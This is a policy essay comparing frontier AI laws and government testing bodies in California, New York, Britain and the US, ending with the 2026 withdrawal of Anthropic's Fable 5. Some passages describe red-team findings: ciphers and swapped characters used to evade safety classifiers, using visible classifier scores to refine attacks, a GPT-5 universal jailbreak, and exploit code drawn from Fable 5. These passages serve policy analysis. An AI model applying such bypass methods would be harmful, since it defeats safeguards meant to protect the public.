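A lawsuit over another California law could put even SB 53's duty to publish at risk. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, violates its First Amendment right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry an appeals court ruling could invalidate AI transparency laws more broadly.

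### The example model under SB 53

Suppose Company A and Company B, from the earlier example, each have more than $500 million in revenue. Both have patched the bypass that outside testers found in 40 hours. Company A's framework requires only that no general bypass is known, while Company B's requires that a skilled team would need at least 200 hours to find one.

Company A can release its model. It doesn't have to show that the next bypass would take longer to find, which was the hardest part of its report under the EU Code. If Company B releases its model without strengthening the filters, it breaks its own framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. It could avoid the penalty by lowering its requirement from 200 hours to 40 before release and publishing a justification. Although the evidence is the same for both companies, Company B faces a legal risk that Company A doesn't,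 because it made the stronger promise.

Each company has to summarize its risk assessment in a transparency report. If the outside testing was part of that assessment, an honest summary should mention the bypass, but it could be as short as "outside testers found one vulnerability, which we have fixed". Readers would not learn that the testers needed only 40 hours or that the bypass worked on every kind of dangerous question. If a company wrote that the testers had found no way past its safeguards, one of its safety staff could report the false statement to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully dismiss them for doing so.

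A month after release, a user publishes a new bypass, and Company A takes four days to fix it. Company A doesn't have to tell the state unless someone has used the bypass to cause serious harm. It has to restrict or retest the model only if its framework requires that. It can leave its transparency report unchanged until it releases a new or substantially modified model.

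## New York's RAISE Act and the ban on unreasonable risk that was removed

SB 53 leaves each company to set its own limit on risk. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills that set a common limit by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the California bill. New York's governor signed the New York bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), on condition that the legislature remove the prohibition.

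### SB 1047 and the veto

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was the first American attempt at such a ban. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not release a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

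The bill did not define "unreasonable", but to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A state agency would have published yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Within 30 days of a release, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the company's protocol was not enough.

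Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was based on too little evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

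None of these reasons was about whether "unreasonable risk" is a workable standard. The first is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law also concentrates on the largest models and companies. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe the explanation at the time and suspected that lobbying or worries about the industry had decided the matter. SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, replied in a statement from his office that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

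### The two versions of the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. The bill's most important clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

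Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace almost the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original on December 19, 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate (2026) published the new text as bill S8828. The two versions differ as follows:

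| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| Harm in question | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
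| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk | No ban based on risk |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | Company describes its own and must follow its description |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summary of risk assessments and results |
| Court orders | Attorney general can seek an injunction | Not mentioned |
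| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June version also defined "deploy" more broadly. The definition covered a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing, so the ban would have applied to a developer that used a dangerous model internally. In the final version, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to somebody else.

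The ban may have been in effect briefly. The original Act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and the amendment that postponed it to 2027 came eight days later. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce the ban during those eight days.

### When the outside audit disappeared

A requirement for independent audits had already been removed from the Act when the legislature passed it. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, nevertheless lists the requirement among the things that the 2026 amendment dropped.

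The bill introduced in March 2025, which is on the New York State Senate's website, required an annual third-party audit, as did the Senate's next version, print A. PolicyRisk's bill history dates print A to June 3 and its replacement, print B, to June 9. Print B, which passed three days later, has no audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted in June that the audit requirement was gone. Cooley seems to have compared the final law with print A, because it also attributes to the original Act a whistleblower protection section that was removed at the same time. Bores explained that New York's labor law already covered most of what that section did.

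The legislature dropped the audit requirement before it passed the bill, and the governor's rewrite later removed the ban. The auditor would have had to assess compliance with every requirement in the relevant section, including the ban, so each year an outsider with access to unredacted documents would have had to consider whether the developer had released a model that was too dangerous. The bill as passed kept the ban but had no auditor, so the attorney general would have had to discover a violation from published documents, incident reports, insiders or an investigation.

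### What the ban would have asked of the example model

Under SB 53, only Company B breaks the law by releasing the example model, because only Company B promised safeguards that would last longer than the 40 hours testers needed to break them. The New York ban would have treated the two companies alike, so Company A could not have used its lenient framework as a defense, and Company B's stronger promise would not have put it at a disadvantage.

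A court would then have had to decide what "unreasonable" means. American courts often judge whether somebody acted reasonably by weighing a possible harm against the cost of preventing it. The federal judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose another month of work on the filters would cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000, and the delay would cost the company $50 million. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the extra month would save an average of 0.18 lives a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $1.8 million, so releasing the model immediately looks reasonable. But immediate release looks reckless if the attack would start a pandemic that killed a million people, because the month would then save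 180 lives a year, worth $1.8 billion. The test record, which is the same in both cases, helps a court estimate how easily an attacker could get past the filters, but the court would have to get the number of deaths from another source.

The state would have had the burden of proof. In an American civil case, the side that sues normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and the bill didn't change that. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the attorney general would lose. The EU Code does nearly the reverse, requiring a signatory to determine that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

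But the attorney general would have had to prove only an unreasonable risk, which is easier than proving a dangerous ability. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice to a working weapon. The state could not prove that the model has this ability, because it probably doesn't, but it could argue that a 30% chance is too high to release the model with filters that fail in a week. A developer could not have escaped the ban merely by showing that its tests were inconclusive, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4.

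The ban applied if a release "would create" an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer believed, but some descriptions made it sound weaker. Bores, the bill's sponsor, wrote in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies could not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe. MultiState similarly described a ban on models that the developer determines to be too risky. On that reading, which the bill's wording doesn't support, a company could protect itself by testing badly. A court might have given some weight to the sponsor's view, but it would have started with the text.

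### Whether a court could have applied it

Judges and juries decide after an accident whether a company took unreasonable risks with a car or a drug, with help from experts who explain the engineering. They could probably have done the same after an AI catastrophe. Judging the risk beforehand, when a ban is most useful, would have been harder. Lawfare described the bill as letting the attorney general enforce "ex ante reasonableness standards", meaning standards that apply before anything goes wrong.

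To get the example model taken off the market while the case continued, the attorney general would have had to learn of the 40-hour bypass, find experts and persuade a judge. The bill required developers to keep detailed test records, but not to submit them before release. A full trial could easily last longer than the model's time on sale. The state would probably have won a quick order only in an extreme case, such as the release of a model that beat experts on every biology test and had no working filters. Even a ban that worked only in such cases would have gone further than SB 53, which permits such a release if the company's framework does.

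The first few rulings would also have clarified the standard for everyone else. If a court had held that a week of outside testing was too little for a model of this kind, other developers would have tested longer. But that process depends on somebody bringing cases and could take years.

### Objections to the ban

Critics mainly objected that the ban was vague. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill had no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for "unreasonable risk" and so left the attorney general to decide what the law meant. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported regulation, as saying some key definitions were too broad or unclear. Hochul seems to have shared the concern. Her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), says that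 the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The complaint about the attorney general is overstated, because the attorney general could only have brought a case, which a court would have decided. Reasonableness is also a common legal standard. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* defended the California bill by arguing that reasonable care is already the default in common law and that nobody would have to "prove" a model safe. Bores pointed out that New York requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect consumer data, and that the attorney general has won cases against companies that didn't.

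The comparison with data security is only partly convincing. Data breaches happen constantly, so companies and courts know a lot about which precautions work. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted pandemics, so a developer could sincerely believe that its safeguards were reasonable but have no earlier ruling to check this against. That uncertainty is a real drawback, but New York could have reduced it by copying the four considerations from SB 1047 or telling an agency to publish guidance. Instead, the final version made the law more specific by removing the ban.

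A vague standard set by law also has an advantage over a precise one that a company writes for itself, because the company cannot draft loopholes into it. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing about the wording of its own framework.

Another objection, from Project DISCO, was that the bill held developers to an unreasonable standard of responsibility for other people's misuse of their models. Project DISCO argued that this was especially damaging for open-source developers, who have little contact with their users. The legislature had partly addressed the objection in print B. A harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design or better safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated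 the harm.

Company A would find it hard to use that defense for biological misuse, since it built filters specifically to stop such misuse. The objection is stronger for a company that publishes its weights. If users can remove any safeguard from a model they run on their own computers, withholding the weights might be the only way to prevent misuse. The ban could then have prohibited open release of the most capable models, and people would disagree about whether this was its main flaw or its main benefit.

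AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked why a developer that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a reasonableness test. The question was fair for the early versions of the bill, though an annual audit could easily miss a model released a month later. It did not apply to the version that passed, which did not require an audit.

Supporters also replied that the bill was less demanding than it appeared. A Lawfare defense of both state bills noted that neither required any particular safety measure, so companies could choose those that least harmed innovation. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, called the RAISE Act "centrally a transparency bill". That is true of most of its clauses, but the ban on unreasonable risk was the one clause a company could break while being completely open about what it was doing.

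### What takes effect in 2027

From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model, as they already do under SB 53. According to City & State, the sponsors won slightly stricter wording than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each matter, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. This gives the attorney general a better argument against an evasive framework, but a company can still set a very lenient limit and describe in detail how it handles it.

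Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The sponsors kept this deadline from their original bill, but it no longer applies to much of what that bill covered. The June version required developers to report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when technical controls had a "critical failure", if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that definition. Company A might have had to report the bypass that took it four days to fix.

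The final version of the RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident, which mostly requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. Developers would therefore report fewer incidents to the state, but they would report them sooner.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. Large developers must pay its running costs and file a statement that lists their owners, addresses and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is the one ban on deployment in the final Act, and it enforces a filing requirement. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement.

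A large developer that commits a more serious violation, such as breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Act doesn't specifically empower the attorney general to seek an injunction, but it leaves other laws in place, and California's attorney general has used such laws against OpenAI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York also has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections. This is a serious gap because the law relies on companies to describe their own safeguards truthfully.

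### Whether the new office could restore a limit

Unlike California's emergency services agency, the office can write rules to implement the Act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It probably can't use this power to bring back the ban, because the legislature repealed it and the Act's examples of possible new rules are all about information, such as sending frameworks to the office. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making major policy on their own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had written after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any.

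The office could do much more to improve the evidence developers report. It could try to require them to report how long outside testers took to find each general bypass, how the risk compares with and without safeguards, and which tests were inconclusive. It might also rule that a framework doesn't meet the "in detail" requirement unless its thresholds are measurable. Company A would then have to disclose the 40 hours, which SB 53 lets it leave out. New York's office would have evidence similar to what the EU's AI Office receives, but it could not refuse a release because the evidence was poor, and the company still wouldn't have to show that the risk was acceptable.

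### Federal attempts to override state laws

Hochul signed the original Act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Berman and Oberfield, warned states that they risked being sued if they regulated AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override the states with a statute, which is called *pre-emption*, or a court could rule that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

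In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Cooley advised companies that the New York and California laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, still described the Act as in tension with federal policy that summer. New York did not resolve this tension by adopting California's approach, because the administration objects to a patchwork of state laws, and a law that only requires disclosure still adds to it.

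Under the final Act, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as New York's, the new office can let developers follow those instead, as long as they send the state a copy of each report. A broad federal pre-emption statute could remove the state's duties without replacing them.

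## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States that cannot block a release

New York's new office will read what developers write about their models, but the law doesn't require it to test them. Two national governments do test models, through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small center in the US Commerce Department. Both bodies have examined models before public release, and both have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. But they depend on developers for access, and neither can block a release.

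### Mandates, money and access

Britain founded AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the government and has no statutory powers over developers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe it as a security research body and note that it could compel companies to share their models only if Parliament passed a law. By 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff, although it pays less than the companies whose models it tests. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said in a speech that its funding is £80 million a year (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

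The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If Metreweli's figure is right, the gap is wider, because a pound is worth more than a dollar. At $250,000 per specialist, the US budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

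Both institutes get access to models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum promising the US institute access to major new models before and after release, and OpenAI had signed an updated version by the time it released GPT-5. The companies did not agree to wait for the testers' approval before releasing a model.

Britain relied at first on an understanding reached at the 2023 summit, and some companies ignored it. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to identify any companies that had refused. No company had broken a law, so publicity was about the strongest penalty available.

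### How a pre-release test works

Both institutes tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter protections in 2025 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Anthropic reported that September that before releasing Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, it had given the testers successive versions of its classifiers and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It had also given them internal documents explaining how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about.

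The testers could also see the scores that the classifiers gave to their messages. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. An attacker who cannot see the scores learns very little when a reworded request is blocked again. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that the rewording helped and can try more of the same. Access to the scores makes a short test much more informative, because testers can find in days a weakness that might take an attacker months.

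The testers tried to get dangerous answers past the classifiers by disguising requests with methods such as ciphers and swapped characters. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic decided that patching only this jailbreak would leave similar attacks possible, so it restructured its safeguards instead. The company did not date the individual fixes, so outsiders can't tell exactly which were in place when each model went on sale.

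No rule sets how long the testers get. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, about two months before the company released ChatGPT agent and three months before it released GPT-5. Both periods are well over the 20 business days the EU Code gives as a guide, but the testers spent much of the time on prototypes, so they would have had less time with the finished models.

The institutes give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Outsiders mostly learn about the findings from the developer's system card. According to the card for GPT-5, AISI found several ways to defeat the model's refusals, and one of them also got past every other layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so it released the model before it finished the repair. It argued that anybody who tried to develop such a jailbreak would have set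 off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

OpenAI may have been right about that, and it was open about the problem. But AISI's opinion of the argument did not affect whether OpenAI could release the model. Likewise, in the example from earlier sections, if AISI's staff had found the bypass in 40 hours and thought the patch inadequate, they could have told Company A and ministers, but the company could still have released the model the next day.

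### Influence without a veto

The institutes have the most influence when they find flaws that the developer wants to fix anyway. No company wants strangers to discover a universal jailbreak a week after launch, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The institutes have less influence when a fix is expensive. If stronger filters would delay a launch by a month or block many legitimate customers, the company has good commercial reasons to decide that its existing filters are adequate.

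Ministers can also ask a company to hold back a model. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had no power to enforce this request. Early test results are more useful to ministers as a warning. If AISI finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, the government can start fixing its own systems before criminals get the model. The Cabinet Office reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI had already found and fixed more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. A few weeks' notice helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

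Some of AISI's influence doesn't depend on early access. It wrote Inspect, a free tool for testing AI models, which other countries' institutes use, including the American one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could build on this by helping to set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service would certify. That would spread good methods widely, but it wouldn't replace access to the models without their safeguards.

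An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models has a reason to be cautious, because it might lose access to the next model if it published a damning report on one. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they rarely see the findings. AISI is also part of a government that wants to use these companies' products in its own defenses.

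Money limits both institutes. Metreweli compared AISI's £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year, a ratio of 25,000 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of that spending has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities and a small team can find serious flaws. But a small team can't examine every important model in depth, particularly when companies release new ones every few months.

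### The American center loses its voice

In 2026 the American center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, giving up the only form of pressure an advisory body can apply on its own. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The Associated Press story doesn't give the center's reason. The center may still send its findings to developers and officials, but customers, researchers and state regulators can't act on unpublished results.

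The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has served as acting director in addition to his main job.

In the autumn, the administration asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs.

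Both effects are possible, and the second might be worth having if the center still published its results. When a body publishes its tests, outsiders can notice signs of political influence, such as a method that changes for no obvious reason. When the reports are secret, nobody outside can compare what the testers found with what the White House announced. The story contrasts the center with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI does not share its test data with the public or set national standards for AI models.

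### Washington asks Britain to wait

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either new or loosely applied, since both institutes had tested GPT-5 before its release a year earlier.

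Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that the model was available only to certain American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate with the US government, which had used export controls against two of its models in June.

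The administration then changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

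Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the restoration of access. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld it before the request became public. Even 17 days is a large part of the short time a leading model stays on the market. Nothing public suggested that AISI had offended either company. It lost and regained access because of decisions by a foreign government.

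The United States had a sensible reason to go first. If a model can find flaws in American power grids, the government will want to fix them before more people can use the model. But Britain has a case for early access for the same reason, since an attacker can use an American model against a British hospital. Simultaneous tests would have served both countries, provided that both could keep the model secure.

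### The case for keeping the institutes advisory

The main British argument against legal powers is that companies might withhold their models in response. On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing on these grounds. He argued that nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a British law on its own would do little to restrain them and could deprive Britain of the technology it needs to defend itself.

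Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, blames regulation for delays to model releases. Smith cites research by GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

These figures are weaker evidence against a testing law than they look. Britain had no such law, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps including data protection rules or a company's decision to launch at home first. The EU has the AI Act and much other technology regulation, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher. But an average over all releases could hide long delays to the few models that matter most for cyber defense, and a badly run approval system could cause more of these delays.

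A better reason for caution is that companies might become less candid. Anthropic gave the testers a list of its known weaknesses, but a company might hesitate to give such a list to an office that could use it to block a product. Even under a legal duty to disclose, the company could supply only what the law specified. The access that made the 2025 tests productive, such as live classifier scores and frequent conversations with engineers, would be hard to write into a statute.

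Other industries have dealt with this problem by separating the people who learn about mistakes from the people who punish them. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA runs, instead of to the aviation regulator, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. Parliament could let AISI test models while a separate regulator made decisions about them, and could bar the regulator from fining a company for a weakness that the company had reported voluntarily. The separation can't be complete, because the regulator has to know if AISI finds that a model's safeguards don't work.

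Speed is the other practical concern. An advisory institute can send a developer a one-page warning on the day it finds a flaw. A body that can stop a release has to gather enough evidence to defend its decision in court, and the company may lose a lot of money while it waits. A deadline would limit those losses. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the regulator orders it to wait. Under a similar rule for AI, a model could be released by default if the testers ran out of time, so an understaffed institute would leave the public exposed to more models that had not been properly tested.

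The American center's year suggests another objection to giving testers a veto. A White House that can direct the testers informally could use their veto to hold up a company it disliked or clear one it favored. Legal powers would therefore need protections that neither institute has now, such as a director whom ministers can't dismiss at will, published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal.

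### The case for legal powers

Supporters of legislation point to the events of 2026. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator". The committee argued that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anybody will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

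The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, with access to models and the power to halt a release as separate items. Parliament could address either one alone. A right of access would have helped AISI with the companies that turned it away after the 2023 summit, but not with the unrepaired jailbreak in GPT-5, which AISI knew about because it already had access.

Metreweli proposed something close to the narrower version on December 5. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access before any commercial release, and compared this with the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines. Those comparisons support a stronger requirement than access, because a regulator can refuse to approve a medicine.

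A British right of access might not have helped much in September either. A law covering only models on sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to American organizations. If the law also covered models that a company planned to sell in Britain later, Anthropic would have faced opposite demands from two governments, and the American government had more ways to hurt it. The right would be more useful against a developer that wanted British customers and whose only objection to testing was inconvenience.

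A government needs to set a limit on acceptable risk before it creates a power to halt releases. AISI's scientists can estimate how long a skilled attacker would need to get past a filter, but they have no special authority to decide whether 40 hours is long enough for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The committee put the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first on its list, and argued that a government accountable to Parliament must make these decisions. That division of labor seems right, and it would also let the testers report a number without having to defend a political judgment about it.

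An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), divides the work in a similar way. NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance, much as federal examiners do at large banks. An examiner present while engineers build the safeguards would learn more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks, but might grow too friendly with the staff.

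The case for a power to stop a release is strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall them afterward. Metreweli's proposal covers these models, and the committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A British law would have limited reach here too, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models and people in Britain could download them from abroad.

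### Where British legislation stands

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. As of early December 2026, Britain still had no law requiring developers to submit models for testing before release.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

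The most concrete step came on October 19, when the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalize those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

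Even Smith's version would be an odd substitute for testing before release. The power would apply to developers that supply an essential service, so it might take effect only after a model was in use, and the bill is about cybersecurity, not biological weapons. The amendment also leaves the details to secondary legislation, on which the government plans to consult the industry, so developers can't yet know what it will require.

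The government usually replies to a committee's report within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027. Reynolds's remarks suggest that it will resist making testing compulsory in Britain alone. Ministers would prefer an international agreement, and plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of introducing British protections before negotiations finish. Until the compact or British protections are in place, a company can lawfully release a model in Britain even if AISI has never examined it, or has tested it and considers it unsafe.

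## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the US voluntary testing framework

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, which neither testing institute has the power to do. The Commerce Department used export law to do this and has never published a standard that the models failed to meet. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that invited developers to submit models for review and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

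### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

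The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

The order sets no limit on risk and doesn't specify what happens if officials object to the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks. The test also covers only hacking, so the model from earlier sections, whose biological safeguards testers bypassed in 40 hours, would not be covered unless it was also highly capable at hacking.

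### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic did not argue that the models were incapable of dangerous hacking. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The case for offering Fable 5 to the public therefore rested on its safeguards.

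According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

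On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had gotten past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat.

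Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that night.

### What the bypass proved

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government considered this serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort after begging them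 for hours to work with us".

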